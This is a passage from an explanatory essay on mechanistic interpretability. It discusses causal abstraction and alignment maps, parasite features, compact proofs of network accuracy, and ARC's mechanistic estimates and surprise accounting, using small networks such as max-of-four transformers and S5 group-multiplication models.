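4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in an order that suits the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

If all five conditions hold and the interventions use values that arise from real inputs, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network. For each algorithm there is a map with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

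The network that compares two pairs can illustrate the proof. The rival algorithm compares $x_1$ with $x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_4$, which requires information that the network's first layer discards. Suppose we restore that information by adding two neurons to the first layer that copy $x_1$ and $x_3$ and have no effect on later layers. Each of the 16 inputs now produces a different pattern of activations in the first layer.

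We then number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading them as binary numbers, and let the map replace the layer's six activations with six copies of the input's number. For example, the activations for (0, 0, 1, 0) become 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2. We assign the first coordinate to the variable "$x_1$ equals $x_3$" and the second to "$x_2$ equals $x_4$". Since each coordinate identifies the whole input, we can look up the value of either variable from its own coordinate.

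If we take (0, 0, 0, 0) as the base and replace the first coordinate of its code with the one from the code of (0, 0, 1, 0), we get 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, a code that no input has. In the rival algorithm, the first comparison is now false and the second is still true, so the answer should be no. To run the rest of the network, we have to convert the code back into activations, and because the code is new, we may choose which ones. We take the activations of some input whose answer is no and set one of the ignored neurons to 0.37, so that no other code has the same activations. If we treat every other mixed code the same way, with a different number each time, the map is reversible and the rival algorithm agrees with the network on every replacement.

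The general proof doesn't require neurons that the network ignores. A small enough change to the activations doesn't change a network's answer, so a continuous region of activation settings produces each answer. If the inputs are countable, so are the codes, and countably many codes can't fill such a region. The proof builds a map of this kind for each layer in turn.

This map is a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. It nevertheless meets both of Chalmers's demands, because each variable has its own part and every intervention has the right effect. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the older ones. The theorem applies only to algorithms that produce the network's outputs, so it doesn't show that a sorting network matches an algorithm for addition. But a large enough sorting network that satisfied the theorem's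 assumptions would match both bubble sort and merge sort, so we would learn no more about its algorithm from unrestricted matching than from comparing outputs.

### Perfect matches with untrained networks

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used distributed alignment search, which fixes which coordinates belong to which variable and then adjusts the map until the network's outputs under interchange interventions match the algorithm's. They compared three kinds of map. The identity maps left the activations unchanged and only selected neurons. The linear maps rotated or reflected the activation space. The non-linear maps were invertible neural networks.

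One experiment used a harder version of the task with two pairs, in which each object is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was right more than 99% of the time. For the algorithm that compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results, identity maps generally did worst. Linear maps did well in the early layers but much worse in the third, which might suggest that the network no longer stores the two comparisons there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The conclusion about where the network stores a variable therefore depended on which maps the researchers allowed.

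They also tested an algorithm that keeps a copy of the first object until the final step. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the network had not lost the information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs gave the same activations. The non-linear map was probably too small to fit a function this complicated. It could match over 99% of cases when trained on only 1,000, but not when trained on the full set. Geiger and colleagues write that reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees, but this is true only for the algorithm that keeps a copy of the first object.

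For the algorithm that compares both pairs, the most powerful maps reached over 80% even on networks with random weights. The results for language models were more extreme. In the indirect object task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

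The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so it doesn't explain the result for these untrained models. The result probably arose because every scored run included a replacement, which let the map push the activations towards the right answer. When we replace nothing, converting to the new coordinates and back has no effect, and an untrained model still fails. Scoring ordinary runs as well would reveal the mismatch, but it wouldn't help with the networks the theorem covers, because they already do the task correctly.

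The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training in the model with 410 million weights, and came close to 100% only at the end. But it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may supply part of the solution.

### How many explanations fit one small network

Several explanations can pass the same test for reasons other than powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to count the explanations that fit it.

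Méloux and colleagues ran every circuit that connects the inputs to the output with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits got every answer right. For each neuron in these circuits, they then listed the logic gates consistent with its activations. Suppose a neuron adds two earlier signals, each 0 or 1, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.5 as true, and an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5. Later neurons may rule out one of these readings, but often they do not. Even ignoring interpretations that differed only by swapping the labels 0 and 1, they found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit and 45,543 in total.

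Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The researchers searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate results and found 159 assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They did not rotate or otherwise transform the activations first, so a ban on complicated maps would not have ruled out these assignments.

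The totals overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible when they locate the same gate in different places. A network may really compute the gate in both places, in which case both explanations are correct. It is more troubling that both algorithms fit, because a researcher who had thought of only one would have found a perfect match and had no reason to look further.

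The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network trained on images of handwritten zeros and ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

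Méloux and colleagues consider whether any of this matters if an explanation lets us predict and control the network. They point to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because two explanations of a network can agree on every input a researcher has tested but disagree on others.

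Sun and Toneva avoid choosing between descriptions by asking only whether two networks share an algorithm. On the indirect object task, the score that had separated sorting from counting transformers averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between them. This agrees with circuit differences that earlier researchers had found. A high score could justify applying an explanation of a small model to a large one, but someone still has to explain the small model. The score measures how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into another's, so using it assumes that linear transformations are the right ones to allow.

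### Allowing only linear maps

Most researchers already restrict themselves to linear maps, with good reason. Neurons and attention heads start by taking weighted sums of activations, so later parts of a network can easily use a variable that lies along a direction. A linear map also can't contain an arbitrary lookup table. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to see the Pythia results as support for linear representations, though they admitted they could not justify this formally.

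The restriction will miss a variable that a network stores in some other way. Geiger and colleagues discuss small recurrent networks that Csordás and others trained in 2024 to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. When a symbol occurred twice, both copies lay on the same line, so no rotation could separate them. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a pretrained large language model. The circles in networks that do modular addition are a milder case. No single direction gives a number's position on the circle, but a linear map can isolate the plane that contains the circle.

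Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine an English language model with an activation $n$ that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They add a neuron whose activation $g$ records the subject's gender. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose $g$ is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", while $n$ is −1 for a singular verb and 1 for a plural one. A linear map can replace these activations with the coordinates $a=g$ and $b=n-g$. Since $n=a+b$, an interchange intervention that changes $a$ from −1 to 1 while holding $b$ fixed raises $n$ by 2, which changes a singular verb to a plural one.

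| | $a$ | $b$ | $g=a$ | $n=a+b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "man" | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source: "woman" | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Base with $a$ from the source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model now continues a sentence about a man with "are" because the map has joined a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Someone who looked only at the intervention might wrongly conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever the inputs form tight enough clusters along one direction and another direction controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

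Real models contain suitable directions without anyone adding a neuron. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, linear maps made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. The maps were rotations that could also stretch and skew two of the coordinates. This algorithm is implausible for English, and the model's behavior on ordinary text would refute it, since a competent model follows "the woman" with "is".

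Their other example is harder to dismiss because other researchers had seriously proposed the algorithm. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens. An interpretability benchmark includes the hypothesis that language models also use a variable for the carried 1. Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, gets over 99% of such sums right, but researchers had failed to find the variable using rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues tried the slightly more flexible maps and found one that passed. Replacing the variable's value for 27 + 64 with its value for 18 + 11, where nothing carries, tended to change the answer from 91 to 81, as expected under the algorithm.

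The two directions involved were at right angles. One separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other changed the answer by ten. Removing both from the model lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts may have compensated, but it seems likely that the model does its addition mainly by other means. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, where the model does use the variable, the separating and steering directions lined up. These checks are useful, but the definition of a parasite feature still depends on an informal judgement that two directions are causally unrelated.

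Whether a map mixes variables may matter more than whether it is linear. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider explanations that assign each concept its own block of coordinates. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every such explanation if it only transforms values within blocks, by any reversible function, and then reorders the coordinates. Any other reversible change breaks at least one explanation. For example, suppose we replace two binary variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $y_1=x_1\oplus x_2$ and $y_2=x_2$, where $\oplus$ is exclusive or. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$, so the intervention no longer sets one variable to a fixed value.

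The map from gender to verb number has the same fault, because $b=n-g$ mixes the two variables. By this standard, it is worse than a non-linear map that keeps them separate. But Zaghw and colleagues assume the right blocks are known, and a researcher with a trained network still has to find them. Their theorem specifies only how to carry a sound explanation over to new coordinates.

### Penalising complicated maps

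We could accept non-linear maps but give less credit to matches that need a complicated one. The results on Pythia suggest that a map's complexity is informative, because the complexity needed for a match fell as the model learned the task. In the model with 410 million weights, a non-linear map with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers did so only later.

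The penalty is hard to set. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to an older debate over probes, which are small models trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. A powerful probe may compute the property itself, so its success doesn't show that the network represents it. Researchers proposed limiting what a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or measuring how much information it takes to describe. They never agreed on how much complexity a given level of accuracy should justify, and the same question applies to alignment maps.

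A penalty would also do little against parasite features, since those maps differ from a rotation in only two coordinates. Preferring simpler circuits does not leave a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node.

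### New inputs and new behaviour

The lookup table in the proof has an entry for every input, so there is no obvious way for a map trained on some inputs to fill in the rest. Sutter and colleagues always scored their maps on new inputs, but in their main language-model experiment the new sentences reused names from the training sentences. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the non-linear map failed on the untrained Pythia model. On the trained model it still matched the algorithm perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well.

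This is the clearest evidence in their paper that a match can reflect something the network has learned. It also shows that testing on unseen inputs is not enough, since unseen names exposed the map but unseen sentences did not. A researcher has to decide which differences should not matter to the algorithm and vary those. Even this test may not detect a parasite feature. The maps for gender and for carrying worked on test inputs that Sutter, Yao and colleagues had held back from training, and a map that joins two directions should keep working wherever the model has both.

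Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion but draw a different inference from it. They hold that a network does implement every algorithm that some map matches to it, because the map gives us real control over the network. If we only wanted to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, it would be hard to require more than that control. But they call an algorithm explanatory only when it also helps us predict what the network will do on other inputs or after further training.

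In one example, a circuit implements an algorithm that does not seem to explain how the circuit works. The circuit works out in one step whether two pairs are alike, meaning both equal or both unequal. It separately records whether the first pair is equal, but never uses the record. With a suitable map, it implements the algorithm that checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. But the map requires odd interventions. To make the first comparison true, we have to fix the record at true and also rewire the circuit so that its answer depends only on the second pair. If a child solved the task in this way, we would hesitate to say that the child had compared the pairs separately. Geiger and colleagues trace this hesitation to our sense of what makes a good explanation, since a child who had only learned the answers in one step might fail on a new kind of object, such as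 arrows.

As evidence that internal variables can support such predictions, they cite 2025 work by Huang and others (not the group that decompiled transformers into D-RASP). Huang's group used linear maps to locate variables in language models, then predicted the models' behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two numbers might fail when the price is in Turkish lira. The variables helped to predict their behaviour in cases that could defeat other methods. Roughly, a model succeeded when it processed the new input with the same variables as the familiar ones.

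This makes prediction a practical way to choose between maps, but it doesn't always single out one. Two algorithms may predict equally well, and a signal that merely accompanies the real computation may predict success without being part of it. Predictions about errors are likely to distinguish between maps better than predictions about success. Llama, for instance, gets about 1% of its two-digit sums wrong. If it relied on the carry variable that the maps found, its answer should be off by ten whenever that variable had the wrong value.

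## Explanations that yield a proof of the network's accuracy

We can prove how accurate a network is on a finite set of inputs by running it on all of them and counting the right answers. This proof is exact and requires no knowledge of how the network works, but it takes a lot of computation. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposes judging an explanation by how far it lets us improve on these two proofs. A good explanation should let us prove a lower bound close to the network's true accuracy with much less computation than running it on every input.

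Each of their proofs combines a program, the verifier, which takes a network's weights and returns a number, with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Researchers write the argument once and then run the verifier on each network, so the length of a proof is essentially the amount of computation in the run. Without understanding a network at all, they could still run it on half of the inputs and prove an accuracy of up to 50% with half the computation needed to run it on all of them. An explanation has to let them prove a higher accuracy than this with the same amount of computation. An alignment map that is really a lookup table can't do so, because checking an entry for every input takes about as long as running the network on every input.

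### Networks that output the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head, no MLP layers and 8,320 weights. On average, they are right on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The head reads from all four numbers, and how much it reads from each depends almost entirely on the number's size. When a number increases by 1, the head reads about 3.4 times as much from it relative to the others. The head then copies what it reads to the output. If the input is 5, 12, 13, 10, the head takes 76% of what it reads from the 13, 22% from the 12, 2% from the 10 and almost nothing from the 5, so 13 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly affects the output, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head.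 Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

### Three proofs of different lengths

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. For inputs of four numbers, this takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion, which is manageable. For twenty numbers, it would take $2^{148}$, roughly a billion trillion times the computation used to train GPT-3.

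A shorter proof uses the fact that the head takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 20, 7, 31, 12. The verifier instead checks simpler inputs such as 20, 20, 31, 12 and 7, 7, 31, 12, which contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. A weighted average can't be worse than the worst of the values being averaged. Gross and colleagues use a more careful version of this idea to prove that if the network passes on all the matching simpler inputs, it is also right on the original. The order of the numbers has little effect, so the verifier assumes the worst case for it. That leaves 87,360 combinations of a largest, a last and a smaller third number to check. They call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It takes about a four-millionth as much computation as brute force and guarantees an accuracy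 of 95.3% on average.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every possible value of the third number. They rely on the explanation's main claim, that the head reads more from larger numbers almost regardless of the last number. If the other numbers are far enough below the largest, the head reads so little from them that the verifier can assume the worst case for what it copies from them. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the gap needed was usually between 1 and 5. The verifier counts inputs with a closer runner-up, about 7% of inputs in that network, as failures. The basic sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 70.2% on average.

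Half of that figure depends on a trick for adding two contributions that vary with the same number. Suppose the first contribution is +5 and the second is −5 when the number takes one value, and the reverse when it takes another. Their sum is always 0, but a verifier that finds the minimum of each separately gets −10. The trick is to move the average effect of the shared number from one contribution to the other before taking the minimum. Without it, the guarantee falls to 34.9%, although the explanation is the same.

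| Proof | Operations | Average guarantee | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| The same, with cheaper error bounds | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves about 790,000 inputs unproved, while a typical network fails on only about 13,000. The proof therefore narrows the errors to about a twentieth of the inputs without identifying them, and someone could run the network on just those inputs. The cubic proof also works well on longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, it guaranteed accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes.

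### How much a proof leaves unexplained

The last column of the table gives the unexplained dimensionality, which is the number of free parameters we would still need to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. Gross and colleagues calculate it by treating each part of the network as a black box and counting the values that part could produce. The brute-force proof treats the whole network as one black box, which gives 64 scores for each of $64^4$ inputs, so the count is $64^5$, or $2^{30}$. The cubic proof needs three tables with 64 × 64 entries and two with 64 × 4, a total of 12,800. Across the 102 proof strategies they tried, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter.

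The measure can be misleading, because 12,800 is more than the number of weights in the network. The cubic proof improves on the weights file because it reduces the number of cases to check, not because it needs fewer numbers.

The guarantees also depended on how well the explanation fitted each network. Some of the sub-cubic proofs replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern, in which the score depends on the size of the number the head reads from. These proofs tended to give better guarantees for networks where this pattern was more dominant. In the clearest case, its dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees. But when Gross and colleagues compared different proofs, those that used more understanding of the network gave worse guarantees, because they were shorter and left out more detail. We therefore can't grade an explanation by its guarantee without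 also considering the length of the proof.

### Why small errors add up

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. To save computation, the shortest proofs keep the main patterns in each matrix and bound the effect of everything else. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the remainder changes the difference between two scores by less than 1.85. This hardly matters, because a score rises by about 7 when the number increases by 1.

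But finding the 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which a shorter proof is meant to avoid. Methods that need less computation give much larger limits.

| Method | Limit on the remainder | Equivalent change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some of them | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Combine the most that each matrix can stretch any input | 43 | 6 |
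| Bound the matrices one after another | 97 | 14 |
| Combine a cruder measure of each matrix's size | 2,732 | 390 |

With the last method, a proof couldn't even rule out that the head prefers a 0 to a 63.

The limits grow because a proof has to allow for the case in which errors don't cancel, even though they usually do. Each entry in the product of two 32 × 32 matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If every term is either 0.1 or −0.1 at random, the sum is typically about 0.6 in size, but it could be as large as 3.2. The gap widens with every multiplication, and after three the worst case can be almost 200 times the typical one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. The remainder wasn't completely random here, though. When the researchers replaced it with random values, the largest difference fell from 1.85 to about 1.3.

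### Two explanations of group multiplication

Rearranging five objects twice always gives the same result as some single rearrangement. The 120 possible rearrangements, combined in this way, form a mathematical group called $S_5$. Researchers have trained networks with one layer of neurons to take two rearrangements and output the combined one, but have disagreed about how the networks do it.

In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that such a network represents each of the two rearrangements as a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and picks the answer whose matrix best matches the product. In 2024 Stander and others concluded that the neurons rule out batches of answers. For example, one neuron might be inactive whenever the combined rearrangement moves the third object to first place. When that neuron is active, it counts against the 24 answers that put the third object first.

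Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found the patterns behind both explanations in every network they examined, so the patterns couldn't settle the dispute. Stander's group had tested its explanation with interventions, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network that the explanation could not fit, so the interventions didn't settle it either. Both explanations also had gaps. The first didn't cover how neurons multiply matrices. The second covered when a neuron is inactive but not how active it is otherwise, which matters because a network whose neurons were often nearly inactive would make mistakes.

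Wu and colleagues found a structure that fills these gaps. In networks trained on rearrangements of four objects, the weights can contain the corners of a tetrahedron. The matrix for each rearrangement rotates or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners change places as the objects do. For five objects, the simplest version has five corners in four dimensions and a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of corners. Adding the contributions of all the pairs gives the right answer a score that is the same for every input, and the highest score among the wrong answers doesn't change between inputs either. A network that followed this explanation exactly would therefore be right on all 14,400 inputs if it was right on one.

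Their verifier builds this idealised network, runs it once, and records the right answer's lead over the next best. It then calculates how much the trained network's scores could differ from these. If the right answer leads by 5 and the differences can reduce the lead by at most 3, the trained network must be right. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, because a false explanation only makes the differences larger.

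Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$, and brute force showed that the networks were almost perfectly accurate. The new verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force, an advantage that should grow with larger groups. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. The verifier based on Stander's explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues also couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation alone.

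Wu and colleagues inspected the 100 networks and found 45 that didn't follow their explanation, for instance because neurons for some pairs of corners were missing. The new verifier guaranteed an average accuracy of 91.7% for the other 55 and 50.4% for all 100, so it guaranteed almost nothing for these 45. This is the best evidence so far that the method can expose a mistaken explanation, because the 45 networks gave the right answers and showed both of the patterns that earlier researchers had relied on.

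The 0% for Stander's explanation is weaker evidence. Someone has to turn each explanation into a verifier, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. One trick doubled the guarantee for the largest-number networks, so a guarantee may be low only because nobody has found the right trick yet.

### Attempts on larger networks

The largest-number transformers have no blocks of ordinary neurons, which are particularly hard to handle in a short proof. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, took on such a block in networks that add numbers by the pizza method. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the neurons double an angle, but only by running every input. Yip and colleagues worked out how the neurons do it. Each neuron has its own angle $\phi$ on the input side and about twice that angle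 on the output side, and together the neurons approximate an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max\!\left(0,\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right)\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Each neuron contributes a thin rectangle under the curve. A verifier can bound the approximation error from the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve alone, without running every pair of inputs. This bound applies to the neurons' output, not to the accuracy of the whole network.

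All of these proofs required a verifier written for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a general recipe based on crosscoders, which are tools trained to describe the activations in many layers with a single list of features. The verifier works out what the network would output if the features were a perfect description, then limits how far the network can depart from it. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the limit on the error after one layer, the limit after the next is

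$$\varepsilon_l=K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can magnify a difference and $\delta_l$ is the new error it adds. If every layer could double a difference and added an error of 0.1, the limit would exceed 100 after ten layers. For a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the recipe gave useful limits within single blocks of neurons but none for the whole model.

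Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved something narrower about larger models. They studied sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time, and calculated a limit on how far the rebuilt activations could be from the real ones if someone replaced words with synonyms. In GPT-2, this limit was larger in later layers. The errors they found by searching directly for bad cases also grew, so the increase was not just a weakness of the proofs. Retraining one autoencoder to reduce the limit lowered it by about 90%. But they had to treat each layer separately because current verifiers can't handle a full model, so their results don't guarantee anything about the model's answers.

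ARC funded the work on networks that pick the largest number, but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC argues that a proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Proving that there is no hidden pattern is often very difficult. The digits of π look random, for example, but proving that they are has long seemed out of reach. ARC prefers to estimate a network's accuracy by assuming that there is no further structure until somebody finds some.

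Jason Gross, who led the original work, is more optimistic. In *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, he told Filan (2025) that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. He regards noise as the main difficulty and suggests retraining networks to suppress it where it does nothing useful. But he also said the project began as an attempt to obtain proofs and became a way to measure explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise presents the method as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

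However, ARC's objection still applies if we use proofs only to grade explanations. Errors that build up from layer to layer are still a barrier, although the networks that find the largest of 20 numbers show that a huge number of possible inputs is not one in itself. If every explanation of a large model yields a guarantee of 0%, we can't use the guarantees to judge which explanation is better.

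## Explanations that predict how often the network is right

Instead of a guaranteed minimum, ARC seeks a best guess of the network's accuracy. Alongside the *AlgZoo* networks, ARC set out its view that explaining a network amounts to producing a mechanistic estimate of the loss that training optimised. In practice ARC mostly estimates accuracy, which is closely related. An estimate is mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's structure, not generalised from examples of its outputs.

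ARC has tried this on the networks that output the largest of several numbers. According to ARC, the argument roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and the estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did. But such an estimate can be wrong, and may need revision if further structure is found. Researchers who study circuits already take the same risk. When one curve-detecting neuron feeds another, they assume that no unnoticed neuron cancels the signal.

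A mechanistic estimate can also be worthless. If a network has to choose one of ten positions, an estimate of 10% accuracy counts as mechanistic, even though it can be made without looking at the weights. ARC grades estimates by how much coincidence they leave unexplained and by how large their error is for a given amount of computation.

### Deducing instead of sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses an extreme case to contrast deduction with sampling. A network takes a string of $n$ bits and returns a number. A simple argument about its structure suggests that its average output is 0, and we know nothing else about how it works. We then run it on a hundred inputs, and it returns 1 every time.

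Sampling would give an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$, or about 0.0001 for 20-bit inputs. It counts the hundred checked inputs and keeps the original estimate of 0 for all the others, because nothing in the network's known structure connects the two groups.

This estimate is a terrible bet, and ARC doesn't deny that sampling works. But ARC argues that sampling shows only that *some* reason for the output exists, while a mechanistic estimate has to include the reason. If the network does always return 1, ARC believes that this has a short explanation, and an estimator given that explanation may answer 1.

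The distinction matters most when the unchecked inputs might differ from the tested ones, because a model that behaves well on every test input could still behave badly in a situation the tests never produced. To show how understanding could help, ARC imagines a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Somebody who knows this structure can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply them to get $10^{-18}$. Without knowing the structure, they would need about $10^{18}$ samples to see a single case.

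### Counting the coincidences

Surprise accounting measures how much coincidence remains once we have an explanation. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin that lands heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. The total has two parts:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first part counts the times that something in the explanation worked out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is if the explanation is true. These parts correspond roughly to the length of a compact proof and the looseness of its guarantee. A proof's length and looseness have different units, which made it hard to compare a short proof with a tight one. The two parts here are both in bits, so they can be added.

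ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Two halves of the circuit each read all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

| Explanation | In the explanation | Given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
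| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also faces an OR in the other, and vice versa | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so seeing TRUE carries one bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noting that the final gate is an OR adds one bit to the explanation but reduces the surprise of each output to $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.415 bits. The last explanation removes the remaining surprise, because it shows that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other. For example, the negation of "A and B" is "not A, or not B". Either a statement or its negation is always true, so the final OR gate must output TRUE.

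The step in the third row is correct and necessary, but it uses 15 bits and saves only slightly more. A researcher who checked the score after each discovery would have little reason to think this one was important.

A score of 23 bits is low, but a better explanation might still exist. To test for this, ARC compares the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Roughly, a process that selects one option in $2^k$ applies $k$ bits of optimisation, which can account for $k$ bits of coincidence. If an explanation leaves more coincidence than that, it has probably missed some structure. Otherwise, ARC calls it a full understanding. ARC had built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it, so there was no more structure to find. By the same standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised a list of facts, as long as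 no other explanation has a lower total.

### A network with ten weights

The *AlgZoo* networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that read a list one number at a time and find the position of the second-largest number. The smallest of these has two neurons and ten weights. It reads only two numbers, so its task is to find the smaller one, and it fails on about one pair in 13,000.

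Analysing this network also showed ARC how to build a perfect one by hand. Call its neurons $p$ and $q$. They both start at 0, and when the network reads a number $x$, it replaces them with

$$p'=\max(0,\,-p+q+x),\qquad q'=\max(0,\,p-q-x)$$

After the second number, the first position gets the score $p-q$ and the second gets $q-p$. For the input (3, 1), the calculation is:

| Step | $p$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|
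| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Read 3 | max(0, 3) = 3 | max(0, −3) = 0 |
| Read 1 | max(0, −3 + 0 + 1) = 0 | max(0, 3 − 0 − 1) = 2 |

The scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position, which is correct because 1 is smaller than 3. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$, the neurons' values are $\max(0,b-a)$ and $\max(0,a-b)$, and the second score minus the first is $2(a-b)$. This difference is positive exactly when $b$ is smaller, so the network is right whenever the numbers differ.

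In the trained network, the second position leads by $ra-sb$, where $r$ and $s$ are positive. Their values depend on which neurons are active, which divides the possible pairs into six regions. In four regions, $r$ and $s$ differ in the direction that favours the right answer. In the other two, they should be equal but differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, or 0.05%. For example, if $r$ is 1 and $s$ is 1.0005, the lead for the pair (1.0002, 1) is 1.0002 − 1.0005, which is slightly negative, so the network wrongly picks the first position.

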